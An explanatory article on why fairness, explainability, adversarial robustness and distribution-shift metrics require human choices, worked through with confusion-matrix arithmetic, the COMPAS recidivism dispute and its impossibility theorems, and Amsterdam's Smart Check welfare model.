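# Metrics for fairness, explainability, adversarial robustness and distribution shift: why they resist definition and rely on human judgement

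## What the four properties are and how they become numbers

Lawmakers, public buyers and engineers ask for four properties in artificial intelligence (AI) systems besides accuracy: fairness, explainability, adversarial robustness and reliability under distribution shift. Most such systems contain a model, a program that gets its behaviour from patterns in past data instead of rules written by a programmer. A lender's model, for example, may use old loan records to estimate who will fail to repay. Checking a system for one of the four properties requires a metric, a rule that turns observations of the system into a number. Somebody has to choose that metric first, because the name of the property doesn't specify one.

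Fairness concerns how a system treats different people, and in practice mostly how it treats groups that differ by race, sex or age. A model that refuses loans to women more often than to men who repay equally well would be obviously unfair. Computer scientists separate group fairness, which compares outcomes between groups, from individual fairness, which requires similar results for similar people, but neither term is precise enough to compute. In June 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, held a workshop on AI evaluation where a panel discussed whether a universal definition of fairness exists. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* says that none does, but that progress needs some reasonable definition.

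Explainability is the degree to which people can find out how or why a system arrived at an output. A lender explains a refusal when it tells the applicant that a short credit history counted most against the application. This is a simple case of feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input's contribution to one output. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft for the same workshop, cites two requirements for an explanation: the person who receives it should be able to understand it, and it should correctly reflect the process that produced the output. An explanation can meet one requirement and fail the other. A printout of every weight in a large model would be accurate but useless to the applicant, while a clear sentence about credit history may misdescribe what the model computed. Faithfulness is the technical term for how accurately an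 explanation reflects what the model did with a given input.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working when someone deliberately changes its input to make it fail. A robust image classifier still recognises a stop sign after someone puts small stickers on it. No classifier can recognise a sign covered in black paint, so the definition is incomplete until someone specifies the perturbation set, which is the list of changes the system must withstand.

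Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. It can happen without an attacker, as when a rural hospital installs a model trained on the records of city patients. The shift is a condition, and the property buyers want is for the model to keep performing despite it. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, point out that the inputs can shift, or the relation between inputs and outputs, and that some shifts are irrelevant. Newer cars may differ from older ones in both acceleration and popular colours, but presumably only the acceleration matters much to a self-driving car.

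### From a word to a number

Operationalisation means turning a property named in words into a metric, a data set and a threshold above which the result counts as a failure. For example, a lender that wants a fair model could count all refusals in each group, or only refusals of people who would have repaid. It also has to decide which groups to compare, and whether to use last year's applicants or this month's, from one region or the whole country. Finally, it has to choose how large a gap between groups counts as a failure, because the word "fair" doesn't specify one. A gap of one percentage point between men and women may be chance and a gap of twenty probably isn't, but the lender still has to set the threshold somewhere in between.

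A bad choice of what to count can be hard to spot because the numbers may look fine. Shen and colleagues give the example of healthcare algorithms that use the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient is. Even if the cost predictions are unbiased, the results can be unfair, because minority groups with poorer access to care spend less on it than other patients who are equally sick. NIST's *Measure*, the part of an official playbook on testing AI systems, warns about such stand-ins, which development teams often construct for things that nobody can observe directly. Its examples are fairness, hireability, honesty and the propensity to commit a crime. It advises demonstrating that the indicator measures the concept it is supposed to measure, which social scientists call construct validity.

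Accuracy needs the same choices, yet people seldom argue about its definition, which is the share of a model's predictions that are correct. They can still disagree about the labels, the record of what the correct answers were. At NIST's workshop, panellists doubted that every task has a single right answer, given how often people disagree even on simple items. The moderator, Ellen Voorhees of NIST, noted that search-engine researchers deal with this by using one person's judgement, a practice that language-processing researchers, among others, have not fully accepted. Once the labels are set, everyone calculates accuracy the same way. By 2021 NIST had spent half a century testing AI systems, starting with fingerprint matchers in the late 1960s, and had mostly measured accuracy and how well it held up under noise and similar difficulties. Its staff wrote that the newer properties would need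 a mathematical formulation or some other explicit test, and that they did not believe one meaningful metric for all of AI was possible.

### One table, several error rates

Most fairness metrics, and many others, start from a confusion matrix, a table that sets a model's predictions against what really happened. Suppose that a lender's model flags applicants who are likely to default, and that the lender, as a trial, lends to all 100 applicants anyway and waits. (Without the trial it would never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, a common gap in real data.)

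| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of the group that truly has the outcome, is 20%. The model is right about 15 + 70 people, so its accuracy is 85%. That is only 5 percentage points higher than the accuracy of a model that flagged nobody, which would be 80%.

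Ten people in the table repaid their loans despite a flag. How bad that is depends on the denominator:

- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people without the outcome: 10 / 80 = 12.5%.
- The false discovery rate is the share wrongly flagged among people flagged: 10 / 25 = 40%.
- The false positive share is the share wrongly flagged among all members of the group: 10 / 100 = 10%.

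A critic of the lender can correctly quote 40%, and the lender can correctly quote 10%. An applicant who intends to repay has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a loan officer reviewing a flagged application would want the false discovery rate, which gives the probability that the flag is a mistake. The selection rate is the share of all people the model picks out, whether or not it is right about them, here 25 / 100 = 25%. Being picked out is bad for the applicant in lending but good in hiring, where the model may pick people for interview.

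To calculate a group fairness metric, evaluators draw up a separate table for each group and compare a rate across the tables. The choice of rate matters because an imperfect model generally cannot equalise every rate when base rates differ between groups. This problem was at the centre of the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores in US courts.

The rates also respond differently to a change in the population. Suppose the lender moves to a richer district where one applicant in ten defaults, and the same model still catches 75% of defaulters and wrongly flags 12.5% of the rest. Among 800 applicants, it now flags 60 who default and 90 who repay. The false positive rate stays at 12.5%, but the false discovery rate rises from 40% to 60%.

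### Labelling, choosing and acting

People take part in this process in three ways. Some supply the labels, such as annotators who mark a message as harmful or clinicians whose diagnoses become the correct answers. Others, who may be developers, auditors, officials or legislators, choose the metric and the threshold. Others act on the result, as a caseworker does with a flagged file. "Reviewer" is a convenient word for a person in any of these roles, and one person can hold several.

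Labelling involves judgement even when it looks routine. Shen and colleagues ask whose perspective an annotator takes when marking content as acceptable or problematic, and whether gender labels include non-binary ones. A common check is to have two annotators label the same items and compute Cohen's kappa, a metric listed in NIST's online catalogue, the *Metrology Center*. The formula is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance). Two annotators who agree on 85 of 100 items, where chance would produce agreement on 70, score (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.5. The score doesn't show which of them was right. Shen and colleagues also leave open what a given disagreement score on traffic images implies for a self-driving car that learned from them.

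People usually act on a result inside an organisation with its own habits. Madeleine Clare Elish of Google described to NIST's workshop how Duke University's hospital used Sepsis Watch, a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. A specialised nurse received the estimate and passed it on to a doctor, who then told the nurse how to treat the patient. Elish argued that nobody could evaluate the model's effect on patients separately from that chain of people. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it also depends on the people who do the overseeing.

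### An early attempt to score everything at once

In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), a team mostly from IBM Research, chose metrics for accuracy and all four properties. They trained four types of model on eight data sets. Gradient boosting and random forests both combine many decision trees, logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, and a multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network. The models sorted rows of a table into two classes, so their rankings are now mainly of historical interest, but the way the team arrived at them is still instructive.

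The largest data set held 1,119,631 US mortgage applications from 2018, and the smallest held 303 records of heart patients in Cleveland. The rest covered poverty in Mexico, incomes in the US census, a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, bank accounts in East Africa, US medical spending and German credit. The team imitated distribution shift by setting aside part of every data set except the heart records, which were too few. For example, it trained models on urban Mexican households and tested them on rural ones.

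| Property | Metric that the team chose | Result by model type |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct predictions | Gradient boosting typically best (7 of 8 data sets) |
| Fairness | Disparate impact: the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the privileged group's | No steady order; varied with the data set |
| Explainability | Faithfulness: correlation between the importance an explanation gives each input and that input's effect on the model's confidence | Logistic regression typically best, perceptron generally worst |
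| Adversarial robustness | Average smallest change to the input with which an attack succeeds | Gradient boosting and random forests typically best, perceptron often worst |
| Distribution shift | The same metrics again, on the part set aside | Gradient boosting kept its accuracy best but lost much of its adversarial robustness |

No model type did well on every count. Gradient boosting, the winner on accuracy, was often near the bottom on faithfulness, and also on balanced accuracy, a variant that gives both classes equal weight. (Even there the formula is less settled than it looks. The one in the paper averages the shares of positive and of negative predictions that are correct, where the usual one averages the shares of actual positives and of actual negatives that the model gets right. On the lending table above they give 77% and 81%.)

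The mortgage data show how much a fairness score can depend on the type of model. In the main part of the data, lenders had approved 94.1% of White and 85.7% of Black applicants, a disparate impact ratio of 0.91. Gradient boosting scored 0.95, close to the ideal of 1, and logistic regression scored 0.25. But a model can score well on disparate impact without being useful. Lenders approved 93.6% of these applications overall, so a model that approved everybody would have scored a perfect 1 and matched the lenders' decisions 93.6% of the time.

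Some of the other results rest on little evidence. The team computed faithfulness from 50 random records and adversarial robustness from 20 in each run, and the German "shifted" group consisted of 37 people. The explanations all came from LIME, a tool that fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour around one prediction. Logistic regression is itself close to a weighted sum, which may be part of why it did so well. Shifts could also reverse a gap between groups. In the census data, 26.9% of White people and 13.9% of non-White people whose native country was the United States earned over $50,000 a year. Among people from elsewhere, the figures were 17.4% and 23%.

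Singh and colleagues also tried to reduce unfairness with reweighing, which changes how much each training example counts according to its group and outcome. Disparities fell substantially in all cases, but adversarial robustness tended to fall too, sometimes markedly. The team had chosen the metrics themselves, picking common, widely understood ones, and acknowledged that other applications might call for different ones.

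### What official guidance leaves to the user

Government buyers are in much the same position. Shen and colleagues examined two procurement checklists clause by clause: the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, which several countries including the UK, India and Brazil have piloted, and Canada's directive on automated decision-making, in effect since April 2019. In 2023, the directive required Canadian departments to test their data for "unintended data biases" and monitor the outcomes of their systems on a schedule. The Forum advises buyers to select data that "fits criteria of fairness", encourage explainable AI and keep testing a model so that it stays accurate. Those clauses contain no formula for bias, no test of an explanation and no limit on drift. Shen and colleagues doubt that a general rule could supply them. They think that useful metrics of data quality depend on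 the application, and that someone will always have to decide how much shift is acceptable in a given setting.

The NIST playbook is far more detailed, but it also leaves organisations to decide what is acceptable. For fairness, NIST suggests a general metric "if appropriate", such as demographic parity (equal selection rates), equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) or equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates), alongside custom metrics developed with the communities affected. Each organisation defines the acceptable difference between groups from its own policies, business requirements, the law and ethical standards. NIST suggests testing explanations for fidelity, consistency and robustness, among other things. For security, it suggests exercises in which testers attack the system, and measures such as the time they need to get past its defences. It asks organisations to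 document how much distribution shift is acceptable. It also suggests documenting the metrics that the organisation considered but did not use, which would help an outsider more than most of the other suggestions.

NIST's catalogue offers formulas to choose from, but a listing there is not an endorsement or a "determination of suitability". One name can also refer to different measures. The catalogue has two entries called attack success rate. One is the percentage of adversarial inputs that a model misclassifies, and the other is the fraction of cases in which an adversary correctly links data to a person's identity or sensitive attributes.

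Newer NIST documents take the same approach. In July 2025 NIST outlined a proposed standard for AI testing, which it did not expect to prescribe particular methods. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, gives organisations a four-stage procedure for designing their own assessments. The agency's overview page, NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* (it now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI"), describes each characteristic as needing its own portfolio of measurements and context as "crucial". The playbook's fairness advice may change because the playbook accompanies NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is under revision after a White House plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects.

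Much of this depends on the people who do the choosing and checking. Shen and colleagues wanted to know what experts could verify in principle, so they assumed there were enough qualified experts to review every system. In its playbook, NIST instead tells organisations to verify that human overseers have clearly defined responsibilities and training for their tasks.

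## The COMPAS dispute: two definitions of fairness that could not both hold

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of rearrest. Courts across the United States use it in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Defendants answer a questionnaire that covers prior arrests, work, housing and drug use, among other subjects, but not race. The software then gives each of them a score from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 "low" risk, 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". (The questionnaire has 137 items, but most of them do not enter the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* of 2018. Equivant is Northpointe's later name.)

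In 2016 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica concluded in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied this, and both sides had correct figures from the same data to support their positions.

### What each side counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored by the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a recidivist, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated both medium and high scores as a flag because, according to Northpointe's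 guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those than in low scores.

After ProPublica dropped people whose follow-up was too short, 7,214 remained, of whom 6,150 were Black or White. The counts below are ProPublica's. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had not flagged, and the positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who were later rearrested.

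| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been flagged, while the tool missed White reoffenders far more often than Black ones. Northpointe relied on the last row. A flagged defendant had roughly a 60% chance of rearrest regardless of race, so a judge could read the flag the same way for everyone. Statisticians call this property predictive parity. Flores and colleagues defended the tool by checking calibration, which makes the same comparison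 at each score from 1 to 10 instead of on either side of a cut-off. They found that COMPAS was at least approximately calibrated.

ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing the tool as its customers, mainly judges, would see it, and that the tool looked very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal. Some critics also thought that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low and should have counted only the highest scores. When the reporters counted only "high" scores as a flag, Black defendants were three times as likely as White ones to be wrongly flagged.

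### Why the rates could not all match

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures were connected by an identity that holds in any confusion matrix. The identity takes three steps to derive. In a group of N people with a base rate of p, pN people will have a new arrest. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

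1. The tool catches a share 1 − FNR of the people who will have a new arrest, so the number of true positives is (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. The positive predictive value is true positives divided by everyone flagged. Rearranging gives false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The false positive rate is false positives divided by the (1 − p)N people who will have no new arrest.

Putting the first two lines into the third, N cancels out:

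FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of reoffending of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The tool catches 300 of them and, to keep its predictive value at 60%, must wrongly flag 200 of the other 500, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, it catches 180 of 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 17%. A developer could raise this rate to 40% by wrongly flagging 280 people instead of 120, but then only 180 of the 460 people flagged in that group would be reoffenders, and the predictive value would drop to 39%.

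In Broward County, the factor p / (1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. If predictive values and false negative rates had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. The difference in base rates therefore explains much of the gap ProPublica found, but not all of it.

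The identity also helps explain the effect of a mistake in ProPublica's data. The reporters dropped people they could not follow for two years, but kept those who had been rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, which lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The predictive values in the table are therefore too high. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, just as the lender's false positive rate stayed the same when the lender moved to a richer district.

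Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar one for scores that stand for probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% turn out to have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
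- Balance for the negative class: the same holds for people who do not have the outcome.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x + y) = y. Two different values of p can satisfy this equation only if y = 0 and x = 1, so the tool must give everyone who will reoffend a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, giving every person the base rate as a score also meets all three conditions, but it doesn't help a judge distinguish between people.

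The proof applies to scores from any source, so a panel of experienced judges who wrote down probabilities would face the same limit as a computer.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out exact equality on several measures at once, but they allow a gain on one measure of fairness without a loss on another, which people often miss. Suppose that better information raises the predictive value in the example above from 0.6 to 0.8 and cuts the false negative rate from 0.4 to 0.2, in both groups. The false positive rate then falls from 40% to 20% in one group and from 17% to 9% in the other. The gap between the groups shrinks from 23 percentage points to 11, predictive values stay equal, and fewer people in both groups are wrongly flagged.

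*The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, proves that ordinary training, with no attention to fairness, produces group calibration in many settings. It also proves that the closer a score comes to the best possible with the available information, the more strongly it violates equal error rates and equal selection rates. A developer who trains a good model will therefore tend to meet Northpointe's definition of fairness rather than ProPublica's, without having chosen between them.

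It also matters exactly which criteria someone wants to combine. Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse, and Northpointe's defenders used both. But a calibrated score can have equal error rates at a given cut-off, as a researcher's post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), points out. Here is a made-up case with a cut-off of 0.5:

| Group | Score | People | Of whom reoffend |
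|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 400 | 300 |
| A | 0.33 | 600 | 200 |
| B | 0.56 | 320 | 180 |
| B | 0.18 | 680 | 120 |

After rounding, each score matches the share of people with that score who reoffend, so the scores are calibrated. Both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. The predictive value of a flag differs between the groups, at 75% and 56%, as Chouldechova's identity requires. The average scores of reoffenders also differ, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires.

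Nobody needs exact equality in practice, so researchers have asked how much deviation would make the conditions compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if all three of their conditions hold to within a small error, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) contains a simpler bound: the difference in base rates multiplied by the average error of the scores cannot exceed a weighted sum of the departures from calibration and balance. With base rates of 50% and 30% and an average error of 0.3, the product is 0.06. If such scores are equally well calibrated in both groups, the groups' average scores must differ by at least 6 points among people with the same outcome, as a weighted average over reoffenders and others. If the base rates were only 2 points apart, the minimum difference would be 0.6 points, which few people would object to.

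Others are more optimistic. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showed analytically that slightly relaxing the fairness criteria lets a large set of models satisfy several of them at once. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, built an optimisation method that adjusts a finished model's outputs. In their experiments it improved fairness in selection rates, error rates and predictive values together, with little loss of performance. These results don't contradict the theorems, because they allow some gap between groups, and how much they help depends on how large a gap people will accept. Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that a calibrated score can match one error rate across groups, such as the false negative rate, but only by a method no better than randomising some of an existing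 model's predictions. A defendant might reasonably object to spending months in jail because of a randomised prediction.

### Which criterion expresses fairness

The argument for equal error rates is that two defendants who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve different scores. In Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely to be flagged than White defendants who did not. Chouldechova calculated the effect of this difference under a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants who never reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more on average than White ones. The argument depends on what a flag leads to. Where a high score brings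 extra support instead of punishment, the higher false positive rate may be an advantage.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reply that error rates depend more on how risk is spread within a group than on how its members are treated. Suppose a court detains everybody whose risk of reoffending is above 25%. If many members of a group have a 30% risk, the court will detain many people in that group who would not have reoffended, even though it applies the same standard to everyone. Fairness depends on what happens at the cut-off (the margin), but error rates average over everyone on either side of it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

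Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrated the point with their own model of violent rearrest in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. The model ranked people about equally well in both groups. A random reoffender scored higher than a random non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among White defendants, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalise the rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the 76% fell to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The Black defendants in detention were then no longer the riskiest but, as the two researchers put it, "simply unlucky". The least harmful way to equalise the rates was to use separate cut-offs, 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants, instead of 25% for everyone. (One sentence in the paper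 reverses these two figures, but the next sentences describe the cut-off for White defendants as too strict, which makes sense only in this order.) The court would then detain some low-risk White defendants and release some higher-risk Black defendants, whose most likely victims live in their own communities.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single cut-off for everybody, applied to the most accurate risk estimates available and set by weighing costs and benefits. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining a person, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. This standard is attractive because it treats equally risky people alike, but someone still has to make the hard choice of how to weigh a crime against a detention. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that detaining Black defendants might cost society more than detaining White ones, which could justify separate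 cut-offs.

The strongest philosophical defence of calibration comes from Hedden (2021), *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, which describes a predictor that nobody could call unfair and checks which criteria it violates. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. Room A has 12 people with 0.75 coins and 8 with 0.125 coins. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins. The predictor predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. If the coins land as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rates are 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. The predictor violates every one of the eleven criteria Hedden lists except calibration, and Hedden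 concludes that none of the other ten can be a necessary condition of fairness.

Hedden concedes that the example is unlike COMPAS because race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and therefore the features used in a prediction. A violation of the other criteria may still be evidence of unfairness, even if it isn't unfair in itself. One group of critics gives the difference more weight. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), a summary of their paper, argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, a book chapter, uses an analogy with hiring to argue against requiring calibration. We don't normally think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because its assessments aren't calibrated across groups, so it is hard to see why an algorithm should meet a stricter standard.

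Calibration is also too weak to guarantee fairness, which is consistent with Hedden's argument. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, so it scores everyone by postcode alone and ignores income and credit history. If Black and White residents of the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn down creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer districts. This resembles redlining, which is illegal in American banking.

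Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the main appeal of calibration, the idea that a score "means the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for one division and not for another. COMPAS scores in Broward County were roughly calibrated by race, but among people with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of women and more than 60% of men reoffended. A judge therefore can't take a Black woman's score of 7 at face value just because the scores are calibrated by race. Wisconsin deals with this problem by using separate tools for women and men, which means taking sex into account in order to be fair. Hu argues more generally that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, because an imperfect one fails at least for the group made up of the people it gets wrong. Hu thinks the other group criteria have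 the same problem when people use them to show that an individual was treated fairly.

Individual fairness seems to avoid this by comparing similar people instead of groups. A defendant could use it to challenge a decision without showing anything about a whole race or sex. But as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues didn't specify what makes two people similar when they proposed the idea in 2012. Corbett-Davies and Goel's own cut-off rule treats people as similar if their risk is similar. Another court might think that age or a history of addiction should count separately, and the principle gives no way to decide whether that court is wrong.

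Causal definitions of fairness consider where a disparity comes from. Race may affect a child's schooling and, through it, a later test score. A college that ignores race but relies on the test would then still let race influence admission. A causal definition can forbid influence along that path while allowing it along others, a distinction that none of the error rates above can make. But someone has to decide which paths exist and which of them are unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) set out formal limits and possible harms of the common causal definitions. A rewritten *Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) drew on that work and proved that one prominent definition would force a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. Other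 definitions, causal and otherwise, almost always led to a class that was both less diverse and less well prepared than one the college could have admitted by aiming for diversity and preparation directly.

They conclude that designers should compare the consequences of different policies instead of imposing a formula, and they think this applies to approximate constraints as well as exact ones. But the proof assumes that a college wants both diversity and academic preparation, so it has less force for someone who thinks certain uses of race are wrong whatever their consequences. Legislators may also want a rule they can enforce. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

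### Rearrest is not reoffending

All these measures require a record of who reoffended, and no such record exists. Northpointe designed its score to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, but tested it against arrests. ProPublica also used arrests, including those for misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. Both would therefore count someone who commits a burglary but is never arrested as not having reoffended, and an innocent person who is arrested as a recidivist.

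Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. Using arrests to measure reoffending therefore distorts the comparison between the groups, which wouldn't be affected much if arrests missed the same share of offences in each. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and three quarters in the other. The recorded base rates are then 20% and 30%, although the true rates are equal. A score that predicts arrests accurately on average will be higher in the more heavily policed group for the same behaviour, and it will pass a calibration test because the test uses the same arrests. The false positive rate is also unreliable, because some of the people it counts as wrongly flagged did reoffend but weren't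 arrested.

The usual remedy is to predict arrests for violent crime, where researchers believe police records are less skewed. The Broward base rates for violent offences still differed, at 21% and 12%. Corbett-Davies and Goel take this as a sign of real differences between the groups that result partly from past discrimination. They may well be right, but nobody can check this against the offences themselves, because researchers can usually observe only arrests and convictions.

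## Amsterdam's welfare model: a chosen fairness metric that did not hold in use

In 2019, Amsterdam's city government started designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model to pick out welfare applications that seemed to need an investigation. The city chose a definition of fairness while it was still building the model, whereas ProPublica and Northpointe argued over a tool that courts were already using. It tested the model against that definition, corrected the model, and tried it on live applications in a 2023 pilot, then gave it up.

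Much of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main article is available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the technical analysis as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the reporters its code and documents but couldn't legally share individual records, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some of its new results differed from its own bias report by more than rounding would explain.

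### A model for the first screening

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. Recipients must repay any benefits they weren't entitled to, and the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

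The city used an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each feature (input). An applicant's score is essentially the sum of the values on those curves, converted to a number between 0 and 1, so an official can see how much each feature raised it. Smart Check had 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

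The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022) says that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check turned out to be biased even without such information. The curves would not have revealed this, because a curve for address counts doesn't show which nationalities tend to have many addresses.

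The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this labelling was prone to subjective interpretation. As with the arrests in Broward County, testing the model against the same labels could not have exposed any bias that caseworkers had put into them.

### Four metrics for the same model

These figures from Lighthouse Reports are for the model before the city corrected it. The last column is the non-Dutch figure divided by the Dutch one.

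| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, among people flagged) | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group) | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, among people who needed no investigation) | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |

Three of the four metrics were worse for non-Dutch applicants, by 29% to 70%. The fourth, the false discovery rate, was worse for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. An official who wanted flags to be equally reliable for both groups would have concluded that the model was unfair to Dutch applicants.

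The table also gives enough information to calculate each group's base rate. The false positive share and the false positive rate have the same numerator, so dividing the first by the second gives the share of each group that needed no investigation. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, which leaves a base rate of 47%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, so the base rate is 60%. Because the base rates differ, the identity from the COMPAS dispute implies that an imperfect model cannot have false discovery, false positive and false negative rates that are all the same for both groups.

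Lighthouse Reports does not say which data set these percentages come from. The city supplied results for three: the training and test data, a trial on recent applications (the "pre-pilot") and the pilot itself. The ratio of 1.29 fits the pre-pilot, in which the model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often. But the base rates look more like those of the training data, where over half of the files were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. The figures illustrate well how the metrics diverge, but they may not be the rates that ordinary applicants would have faced.

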